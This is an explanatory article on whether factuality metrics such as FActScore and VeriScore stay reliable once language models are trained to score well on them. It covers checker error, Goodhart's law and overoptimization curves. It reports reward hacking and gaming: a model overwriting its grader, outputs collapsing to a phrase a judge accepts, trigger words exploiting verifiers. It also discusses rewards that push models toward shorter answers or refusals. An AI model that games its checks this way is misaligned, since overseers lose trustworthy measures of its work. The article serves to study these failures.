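# Do factuality metrics stay valid when language models are trained to score well on them?

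## How a factuality score is computed, validated and used as a reward

Language models often mix true and false statements in one answer, and even in one sentence. An automatic factuality metric measures this by splitting an answer into short claims, looking for evidence on each claim, and reporting how many the evidence supports. Researchers built such metrics because human fact-checking is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about $4 per biography to have people check model-written biographies, which typically contained 26 to 41 separate claims each.

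At first, researchers used these metrics only to compare finished models. But a program that can grade answers at low cost can also grade them during training, and since 2023 several groups have trained language models to score well on these metrics. Human judgments validate a metric only for the kind of text that people checked, mostly ordinary model outputs. Training against the metric changes the text a model produces, so a metric that tracked human judgment before training may not track it afterwards.

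### From an answer to a score

A metric of this kind runs as a pipeline, called a checker below, that extracts claims, finds evidence and gives verdicts. For example, in the data of Min and colleagues, a model was asked for a biography of the singer and actress Ylona Garcia. In one sentence, it wrote that she had appeared in three television shows, which it named.

The first step is extraction, in which a language model rewrites the sentence as a list of claims, each containing one piece of information. This sentence yields eight claims: that Garcia has appeared in various TV shows, that one of them was *ASAP*, what the letters ASAP stand for, that *ASAP* is a TV show, that Garcia appeared in each of the other two programs, and that each of those is a TV show. The second step is a search for evidence. FActScore's automatic version retrieves five passages from Garcia's Wikipedia page. A second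 language model then reads the passages with one claim and answers whether the claim is true or false.

Human fact-checkers also labeled these eight claims. They marked the first four as supported, the other two appearances as not supported, and the last two claims as irrelevant, since it hardly matters that a program is a TV show if Garcia was never in it. Irrelevant claims did not count as supported but stayed in the total, so the sentence scores 4 out of 8. The automatic version has no "irrelevant" label, so it would score the same sentence 6 out of 8 if the retrieved passages confirmed that both programs are TV shows.

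Three quantities summarize the result. Write T for the number of extracted claims and S for the number of supported ones. Factual precision is S/T. The detail level is S itself. The third quantity, F1@K, combines precision with a rough measure of completeness:

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P + R_K}$$

K is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer. F1@K is zero when S is zero. The Garcia sentence has a precision of 0.5 and a detail level of 4. With K = 20, its recall is 0.2 and its F1@K is 0.29; with K = 5, its F1@K is 0.62.

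That sensitivity matters because nobody knows the right K. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) set it to the median number of claims per answer across all the models tested, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for everyday chatbot requests. A model's score therefore depends partly on which other models it is compared with. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) rescored the same biographies with medians from different pools of models, and the average F1@K fell from 0.442 at K = 5 to 0.331 at K = 29.

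Precision and F1@K also reward doubtful claims differently. Suppose a model can add one more claim, which the checker would accept with probability p. The claim raises precision on average only if p is higher than the current precision, so the model scores better by leaving out claims that are less certain than the rest of its answer. The threshold is lower for F1@K. As long as S is below K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K), and the extra claim raises the score on average whenever p is more than half the current score. For an answer that scores 0.37, a claim with a 19% chance of acceptance is worth adding. Once S reaches K, recall cannot rise further, and an extra claim helps only if it raises precision.

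FActScore measures only precision and excludes answers in which the model abstains by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. Min and colleagues pointed out that a model could therefore raise its score by abstaining often or writing fewer facts, and recommended reporting the abstention rate and the number of claims alongside the score.

### What the metrics extract and where they look

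FActScore assumes that whether the source supports a claim is not open to debate, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because together they roughly satisfy these assumptions. The extraction step takes claims from everything in the text, which is reasonable for a biography but much less so for an essay with opinions, advice or hypothetical examples. It also leaves pronouns unresolved, so a claim can be "His notable film credits include The Game", with no indication of who "his" refers to.

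SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, moved the evidence search from Wikipedia to Google and added two steps after extraction. One rewrites vague references so that each claim stands on its own, and the other drops claims that are not relevant to the prompt. The same paper introduced F1@K. Song and colleagues criticized SAFE because its extraction prompt is nearly the same as FActScore's, the extra steps are slow and costly, and the relevance check sometimes discards good claims. SAFE also splits sentences too finely. For example, it turned one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, beginning with "Longwood House is a place."

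Their own metric, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The extraction model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, and can fill in names from this context. It skips advice, fiction and opinion. GPT-4's answers yielded about two claims per sentence for biographies and 0.03 per sentence for short stories. Three human raters compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query and gives the verifying model the titles, links and short snippets of up to ten results. It does not test whether a claim answers the prompt.

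In all these metrics, "unsupported" means that the evidence does not support the claim, which may still be true. Song and colleagues had annotators check 320 claims against the search results for each. The annotators found support for 55% and a contradiction for under 3%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, often because the snippets did not mention some part of the claim. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into a single "unsupported" verdict. A true but obscure claim that the search results do not support therefore lowers an answer's score as much as an invented one.

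How often this happens depends on the source. Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, and found support for three. The gap looks much bigger in a newer comparison by Amatya and colleagues, who used one model to check the same biography claims against both sources. Wikipedia passages supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported, and precision was about twenty points lower with Wikipedia for every model that wrote at length. Some of that gap may come from the retrieval method, which used windows of only 25 words. Either way, a precision score means little unless the evidence source is named.

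### Measuring agreement with people

Validating a checker means comparing its verdicts with human verdicts on the same claims. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of claims on which the two match. It flatters a checker when one verdict dominates: if people accept 90% of claims, a program that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

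Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each of the two raters gave "supported" verdicts at random but at their usual rate. A kappa of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Amatya and colleagues report the most recent figures for VeriScore. Two of them labeled 300 claims drawn from the answers of one untuned model and five factuality-tuned versions of it. VeriScore matched the annotators' consensus on 84% of the claims (kappa 0.65, which implies a chance agreement of about 55%), while the annotators matched each other on only 78% (kappa 0.50). The consensus leaves out every claim on which the annotators disagreed, and those are presumably the hard ones, so these figures do not show that VeriScore is a better judge than a person.

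Agreement on single claims is also different from accuracy in scoring a whole model. Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 claims are supported. A checker that wrongly accepts 10 unsupported claims and makes no other mistakes gives a score of 70%. A checker that wrongly accepts 10 claims and wrongly rejects 10 others makes twice as many mistakes, but it gives the correct score of 60% because its errors cancel.

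Min and colleagues originally validated FActScore in roughly this way. They had people check biographies of 183 individuals written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, a system with web search. Two fact-checkers independently labeled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of claims for the three systems, respectively. Min and colleagues then tested several automatic versions against the human labels. The table shows the two they went on to recommend. "Error" is the distance in points from the human score, and "claim-level F1" measures how well the version finds unsupported claims.

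| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human score (%) | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| Error, Llama-based version | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
| Error, ChatGPT-based version | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| Claim-level F1, Llama-based version | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| Claim-level F1, ChatGPT-based version | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

The ChatGPT-based version judged individual claims more accurately for all three systems. Its estimate of the overall score was still further off for two of them, because most of its mistakes were in the same direction, accepting unsupported claims. The paper's headline error rate of under 2% requires choosing the right version for each system, since neither version stays under 2% on all three. So in 2023, before anyone had trained a model to score well on FActScore, the checker's accuracy already depended on which system had written the text. Min and colleagues noticed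 this and suggested studying how the distribution of model outputs affects the estimate.

The drop in F1 from left to right needs careful interpretation, because unsupported claims are rarer in PerplexityAI's answers, and rarer claims are harder to find without many false alarms. A program that rejected every claim would have an F1 of 71.4 on InstructGPT but only 30.9 on PerplexityAI. Still, the same difficulty should arise with any model that training has made more factual.

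A third common measure is correlation across systems, which shows whether a metric ranks models in the right order. The two versions in the table correlated at 0.99 over 13 sets of biographies, 12 by language models and one by people. This is limited evidence of agreement with human verdicts, because it compares two automatic scores with each other. The comparison with human verdicts covered just three systems, all of which both versions ranked correctly. When the score is used as a reward, it has to distinguish between several answers by the same model to the same prompt, rather than rank models. The differences between those answers are smaller, and averaging over hundreds of biographies does not help.

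### From metric to reward

Training against a checker usually starts from an objective with two terms:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The model being trained, π_θ, assigns a probability to every possible answer y to a prompt x. The first term is the average reward r of the answers it writes, where the reward might be factual precision. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen copy, π_ref, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. A larger coefficient β penalizes this movement more heavily.

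*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The paper also shows that the optimal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If two answers start out equally likely and score 0.8 and 0.6 on precision, the optimum makes the first about 7 times as likely as the second at β = 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.02. If the gap of 0.2 comes from the checker's mistakes, training amplifies those mistakes just as much.

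The KL penalty depends only on how far the model has moved from its starting point. It penalizes a shift toward truer answers as much as an equally large shift toward answers that only score better with the checker. It therefore limits reward hacking (raising the reward in ways that do not serve its purpose) but does not rule it out. The penalty can also preserve what the model already does well. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Tong Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives low reward to answers with errors and relies on the KL penalty to keep the starting model's correct answers likely.

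#### Preference tuning

The first way to use a metric as a reward is to score a fixed set of answers. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people and scored every one with FActScore. They formed all possible pairs for each person, labeled the higher-scoring biography in each pair as preferred and dropped ties. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so this gives up to 13,320 training examples without any human labeling.

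DPO, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains on such pairs directly. Its loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each logarithm says how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, and the updates are largest for pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The KL-penalized objective is built into this formula. If the preferences follow a standard statistical model of pairwise choice, minimizing the loss leads to the same optimum, with no separate reward model and no new sampling.

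Converting scores into preference pairs discards the size of the gap between them. A biography scoring 0.81 beats one scoring 0.80 just as one scoring 0.9 beats one scoring 0.3, although the 0.01 difference may be only checker noise. To address this, Xilun Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, kept only the pair with the widest gap in VeriScore precision for each prompt, and only if that gap exceeded 0.1. They also required the two answers to be within about 10% of each other in length, because more factual answers tend to be shorter and DPO would otherwise train the model to write shorter answers.

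#### Online reinforcement learning

The second route scores new answers throughout training. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics, samples a group of answers to each prompt from the current model and scores them all. It then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Answers with a positive advantage A_i become more likely and the others less likely, and a clipping rule limits how much the probabilities can change in one update. Suppose four biographies have precision 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.65, so training reinforces the last two and discourages the first two. Training can therefore reinforce an answer with low precision if it scores above its group's mean.

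Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small differences in score into large advantages. Four biographies scoring 0.69, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 produce advantages of up to 1.4 in size, slightly more than the 1.3 in the previous group, although a single doubtful verdict could account for the whole spread. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a source of bias because it gives some questions more weight than others. It also identifies GRPO's division by answer length as a source of bias, and proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops both. Xilun Chen and colleagues use Dr. GRPO, so their advantage is the reward minus the group mean.

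Implementations also differ in how they apply the KL penalty, if they use one. The older algorithm PPO subtracts it from the reward at every token, so the total grows with the length of the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) notes that this may discourage long answers, which matters for the detail level. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss instead. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), Dr. GRPO removes the penalty, but Xilun Chen and colleagues kept a KL term in theirs. The name of an algorithm therefore does not reliably show whether anything kept the model near its starting point.

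Online training also needs a fast checker. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, so checking four answers for each of 4,000 prompts one at a time would take 22 days. Xilun Chen and colleagues cut the time to under five seconds per answer by running the language-model calls and searches in parallel. At that speed, checking the same number of answers would take less than a day.

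The two routes differ in which text the checker scores during training. In preference tuning, it scores only answers from the starting model, which are much like the outputs on which people validated it. It scores the tuned model's answers only afterwards, during evaluation. Tian and colleagues also used FActScore for that evaluation, and added a human check that favored the tuned model too. In online training, the checker scores the model's outputs as they change, and those scores feed into the reward. *DeepSeekMath* reports that samples from the current model differ little from the starting model's at first but more as training goes on, and warns that an old reward model may then no longer be good enough. One version of GRPO therefore keeps retraining the reward model on new samples. Xilun Chen and colleagues do not retrain theirs, and use the same off-the-shelf Llama model to extract and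 verify claims throughout training.

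## Why agreement with humans can fall once a metric is optimized

A factuality score may rise after training because the model's claims have become more accurate, but it can also rise because of checker error or missing criteria. Checker error means that the checker judges the tuned model's answers less accurately than it judged the ordinary answers on which people validated it. Missing criteria means that the checker's verdicts are right, but the score leaves out something people want, such as relevance or detail.

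New human labels on the tuned model's claims can reveal the checker's errors but not criteria missing from the metric, because people who judge only whether each claim is supported will still agree with the checker. People have to judge whole answers to find those missing criteria.

### Checker error in numbers

Let p be the share of a model's claims that are true, a the share of true claims that the checker accepts, and b the share of false claims that it accepts. The precision score is then

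$$\text{score} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

Suppose 60% of a model's claims are true, and the checker accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The score, which is the share of claims accepted, is 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. If training changes the false claims so that the checker accepts 30% of them, the score rises to 0.66, although still only 60% of the claims are true. Anyone who assumed the original error rates still held would conclude that 70% were true.

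The table adds two further cases. All figures except kappa are percentages.

| | True claims (p) | True claims accepted (a) | False claims accepted (b) | Score | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 90 | 10 | 58 | 90 | 0.79 |
| Checker accepts more false claims | 60 | 90 | 30 | 66 | 82 | 0.62 |
| The same, and the model is less truthful | 50 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 80 | 0.60 |
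| Model drops its obvious errors | 80 | 90 | 20 | 76 | 88 | 0.65 |

In the third row, the score is higher than before training even though the model makes more false claims. The last row shows that agreement can also fall when training has worked. For example, half of the original false claims might be obvious errors that the checker always caught, and the other half subtle errors that it accepted 20% of the time. If the model replaces the obvious errors with true claims, only the subtle ones remain, and b doubles from 10% to 20%. The checker still accepts each kind of claim at the same rate, and the model has not learned to fool it. A fall in agreement therefore does not prove reward hacking. Telling these cases apart requires human labels to measure p, a and b separately.

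Some evidence suggests that better models make errors that are harder to catch. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a model that judged answers without an answer key. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models that wrote them got stronger. That comparison did not involve training against the judge, and the survey notes that nobody has directly measured how often such training uncovers errors that a model can exploit.

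### What a correct checker can still miss

Suppose someone asks when a museum opens on Sundays. One answer gives the hours and nine other true facts about visiting, while another gives ten true facts about the building's history. Both have a precision of 1.0 and a detail level of 10, so a perfect checker would score them the same. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, in which a reward combines many human criteria into one number and very different behaviors earn equal reward. Training then doesn't favor the better behavior and can drift toward whichever is easier to produce. With factuality metrics, the easier behaviors include leaving out uncertain claims and adding filler claims.

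A better checker does not solve this problem. Gupta and Joshi review a study that trained models on medical questions, using a judge that marked each answer against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, checker error grew during training, as the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Even so, when other judges compared whole answers without the list, they preferred the original model's answer on 78% of prompts, because the list had left out things that mattered.

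### Random and systematic errors

The harm that checker errors do during training depends on whether the model can learn to cause them. Most of the evidence comes from verifiers, which mark a whole answer to a mathematics or coding problem as right or wrong. Accepting a wrong answer is a false positive, and rejecting a right one is a false negative. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the prompt or the answer, such as a keyword.

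A model cannot learn to exploit a checker's random errors. If a checker misjudges one claim in ten at random, no choice of words makes a false claim more likely to pass. Because the errors partly cancel, they make the precision score of a 30-claim answer vary by only about 5 points (one standard deviation), and they average out over thousands of training answers.

The remaining signal is weaker. The formula above equals b + (a − b)p. GRPO and its variants compare answers to the same prompt, so the constant b cancels and every real difference in truthfulness is multiplied by a − b. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, call this factor J and analyze how it affects training with a noisy verifier. When J is positive, the model still learns, but more slowly. When J is zero, the model drifts, and when J is negative, it gets worse. In the example above, J falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

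Experiments mostly find that random errors in the reward do limited harm. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, a Qwen model reached 72% on a mathematics test when the verifier gave the wrong reward on 40% of the training questions, compared with 76% when all rewards were correct. A Llama model in the same study collapsed at 30% noise. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write code. It stayed within about one percentage point of its result with correct rewards at noise rates of up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%, though they say these figures do not establish a general threshold. In another study, with a fixed amount of training and a KL penalty, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 31 points, depending on the model.

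#### Errors that a model can learn to produce

Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on arithmetic problems with known answers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and deliberately built systematic errors into the verifier. With a correct verifier, accuracy reached 85.6%. In one run, the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and accuracy stalled at 64.3%. In another, the extra accepted word was "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

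The two words caused different damage because they appeared with different kinds of answers. Models that learned to say "Certainly" put it in front of mostly sound arithmetic. Models that learned to say "python" wrote code that nobody ran, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have had under a correct verifier. They repeated the experiment with many three-word phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one usually led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a positive conditional advantage could still spread because they appeared alongside correct answers, while rare phrases with a negative one disappeared.

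The verifier's error rate before training did not predict these outcomes. In one version, the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, whether too high or too low. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range to cover only answers on one side. The new verifier made fewer errors at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it trained the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

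Systematic false negatives did less harm. A verifier that rejected every answer in English initially rejected nearly all correct answers. One model then learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to insert repeated words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic, though with a delay. With a factuality checker, the equivalent would be a model learning to phrase true claims in a way the checker recognizes. In the running example, raising *a* from 90% to 100% would lift the score from 0.58 to 0.64 without making the model more truthful, but it would not reward false claims either.

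#### False positives that did little damage

These faults were artificial, and natural ones can be milder. Following a preregistered analysis plan, Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, compared two versions of a small coding model trained on 250 programming tasks. One version was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, which some wrong programs also pass. The other was rewarded for passing about 100 different tests per task. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the model trained with the stronger tests was only 0.2 points better, with a gap of at most about 0.75 points at 95% confidence.

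Nearly half of the false positives were wrong programs, and the rest were not clearly wrong. The share of false positives did not grow over 400 training steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. The results might differ with larger models or longer training.

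One likely reason for the contrast is that some errors can be reused more widely than others. The word "python" earned a reward on every problem, whereas a wrong program that passes three weak tests usually helps on only one task. If the same holds for factuality, a model would learn little from a checker that wrongly accepts one false claim about one person, but wrongly accepting a whole style of claim would reward a habit that works on every prompt. Either way, the inflated reward would be a misleading measure of quality. In Zhang's experiment, it overstated performance by about 8 points even though training did no harm.

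### Four variants of Goodhart's law

The general idea behind these failures is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. This is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

**Regressional.** Selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose an answer's score is its true precision X plus independent noise Z that averages zero, and that both follow a normal distribution. An answer with score s then has an expected true precision of

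$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

where μ is the average. If true precision varies by 10 points (one standard deviation) between answers and the noise by 5, the fraction is 0.8, and an answer that scores 15 points above average is really about 12 points above it. If true precision varies by only 5 points, as it might among answers by one model to one prompt, only half of the lead is real. This effect is unavoidable with any imperfect metric, but on its own it never makes truthfulness fall as the score rises. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone: the tallest candidates are probably not the best players, but they are still better than average.

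**Extremal** failure can occur when optimization produces answers unlike those on which people observed the link between score and truth. Either the metric was an approximation that worked only for ordinary answers, or the link itself is different for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant compare the second case to a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure. Extremal failure is the main worry with factuality checkers once training changes a model's outputs.

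A feature may be correlated with truth without causing it. For example, claims with exact dates may be true more often because models tend to give dates when they know a subject well. If a checker relies on this pattern, training a model to add dates would raise its score without giving it any more knowledge.

In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals responds to the metric. In the story that gives the "cobra effect" its name, officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Whether a language model in training counts as such an agent is debatable, but some do attack their graders. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that could overwrite the program that graded it and eventually did so in 99.9% of its attempts. A factuality checker usually reads only the answer, so the model can't overwrite it. But text alone can still fool a language model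 that acts as judge. In another study Gupta and Joshi review, 94% of a trained model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge tended to accept.

These variants of Goodhart's law differ in how much harm further optimization does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when optimizing the metric further does not help the real goal, and strong when it harms that goal. They prove that the difference depends on how often the metric is very wrong. If very large errors are not rare enough, heavy optimization favors outputs with those errors and harms the real goal. Their result concerns the limit of extreme optimization, so it does not apply directly to precision, which cannot exceed 1, but it suggests that a checker's worst errors matter more than its average error.

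### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline for reward models, which are language models trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Collecting enough human judgments to track the true quality of every trained model would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They had the gold model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models and tracked its score from the gold model.

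They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favorite, with no further training. The alternative was online reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases they measured how far the outputs had moved from the starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R, set to zero for the starting model, followed these curves:

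$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In both curves, quality rises to a peak and then falls, while the small reward model's own score keeps rising. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak for best-of-n at d = α/(2β), and the gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, because its slope is infinite at d = 0.

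Gao and colleagues link α to regressional effects and β mostly to extremal ones. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality started to fall later, and training them on more data also helped. A larger language model gained less from optimization but did not overoptimize more. The gold scores of models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early, since it did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

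The pattern also appears outside online training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar preference-tuning methods when GPT-4's choices between answers replace the gold score. A quadratic in d fits about as well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

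Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far it is worth going. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly with

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more benefit and risks overoptimization. More data helps only slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

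All of these curves come from rewards based on general preferences, and another model always judged quality. None compares a factuality metric with human fact-checking. Many factuality checkers also rely on an off-the-shelf language model, so M has no clear counterpart. The curves are a good reason to expect that truthfulness could peak and then fall while a factuality score keeps rising, but they do not show when that would happen.

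Gao and colleagues also point out that their setup measures only the gap between a reward model and its labels. If the labels miss some of what people want, the true decline could be worse than the curves suggest.

### Whether accuracy before training predicts the result

Validating a metric once would be enough if the most accurate reward reliably produced the best model. That is close to true for best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on a benchmark of good and bad answers, then used each to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results on those tests.

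The results of training were harder to predict. Malik and colleagues trained one language model with PPO against 17 of the reward models. The weakest ones gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 69 did roughly equally well. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different model family than the model being trained, or had been trained on different prompts. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) suggests that this happens partly because a reward model scores only the current model's answers to the training prompts during training, whereas a benchmark may contain very different text.

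Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found an even weaker link. They trained four language models against 13 reward models each and used a separate reward model as the standard of true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. This held even for a version of accuracy designed to ignore harmless errors.

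One explanation is that some reward errors affect training more than others. A high reward for a bad answer can lead to reward hacking. An error has little effect if the model almost never writes the answer, or if a poor answer still scores below the current average. Some errors even help. If the model writes a mediocre answer much more often than an excellent one, training on correct rewards can first make it favor the mediocre answer for a long time. Scoring the mediocre answer too low steers the model directly toward the excellent one.

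A verifier's accuracy is at least a rough guide to whether training with it will help. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Beyond that, more accuracy may add little. In another study, a verifier that was much more accurate than a rule-based one improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

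Even an error-free reward can give poor results. Shang and colleagues trained a model to follow two instructions at once, where one might be to start the response with a verb. When the reward gave half a point for each instruction, it measured partial success accurately, but the model sometimes learned only the easier instruction. The model could learn both when it was rewarded only for following both. Factual precision also gives partial credit, so a model could learn to produce mostly accurate answers, even with a perfect checker, if these are much more common than fully accurate ones at the start of training.

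## Shorter answers and refusals

A model can raise its precision by leaving out uncertain claims, but readers may then get fewer true claims. Suppose it could make ten claims in answer to a question. Four have a 0.95 chance of being true, three have a 0.7 chance and three have a 0.4 chance. The table compares an answer containing all ten with answers that keep only the seven or four claims most likely to be true. It assumes that the checker makes no mistakes, so every true claim counts as supported.

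| Answer | Expected true claims | Expected false claims | Precision | S/(1+T) | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 7.1 | 2.9 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Best seven | 5.9 | 1.1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Best four | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Precision ranks the four-claim answer first, although it contains only about half as many true claims as the full answer. Each cut also increases the gain from the next. The full answer averages 0.71, so removing only the 0.7 claims would barely change its score. Once the 0.4 claims are gone, the average is 0.84, and removing the 0.7 claims raises it by another 11 points. Precision doesn't reward keeping all four remaining claims either, since a single claim with a 0.95 chance of being true scores as well as four.

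Xilun Chen and colleagues use S/(1+T) as the factuality term in their reward, adding one to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This lowers the scores of very short answers the most. An answer with one correct claim scores 0.5 and an answer with fifty correct claims scores 0.98, although both have a precision of 1. In the example, though, S/(1+T) still ranks the answers in the same order as precision. F1@10 reverses the order because the shorter answers lose more in recall than they gain in precision. This reversal depends on K. At K = 5, the seven-claim answer would come first with an expected F1 of about 0.90, ahead of the four-claim answer at 0.84 and the full answer at 0.82.

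The best answer for a reader depends on how much harm a false claim does. If it does as much harm as a true claim does good, any claim with a better than even chance of being true is worth making, and the seven-claim answer is best. If it does three times as much harm, a claim needs a better than 0.75 chance, and the four-claim answer is best. Dropping the 0.4 claims removes an average of 1.8 false claims and 1.2 true ones, while dropping the 0.7 claims removes 0.9 false claims and 2.1 true ones. Both cuts raise precision, whatever the reader's threshold.

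Tuned models sometimes become less detailed. Before reinforcement learning, Xilun Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on the most precise of ten sampled answers to each prompt. Average precision on six benchmarks rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, while the detail level fell from 23.5 supported claims to 17.5. But after they then trained the model online on S/(1+T) alone, precision reached 69.7% and the detail level rose to 30.0, even though this reward favors short answers.

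### What a refusal pays

A model that refuses to answer makes no false claims at all. Whether training encourages this depends on three numbers: the reward a for a correct answer, the penalty w for a wrong one and the reward c for a refusal. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns pa − (1 − p)w on average. Refusing therefore pays better whenever

$$p < \frac{c + w}{a + w}$$

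*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models using GRPO, with a reward of +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for a refusal. An answer with probability p of being correct therefore scores 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below 2/3. If p is 60%, for example, answering scores 0.8 on average and refusing scores 1.

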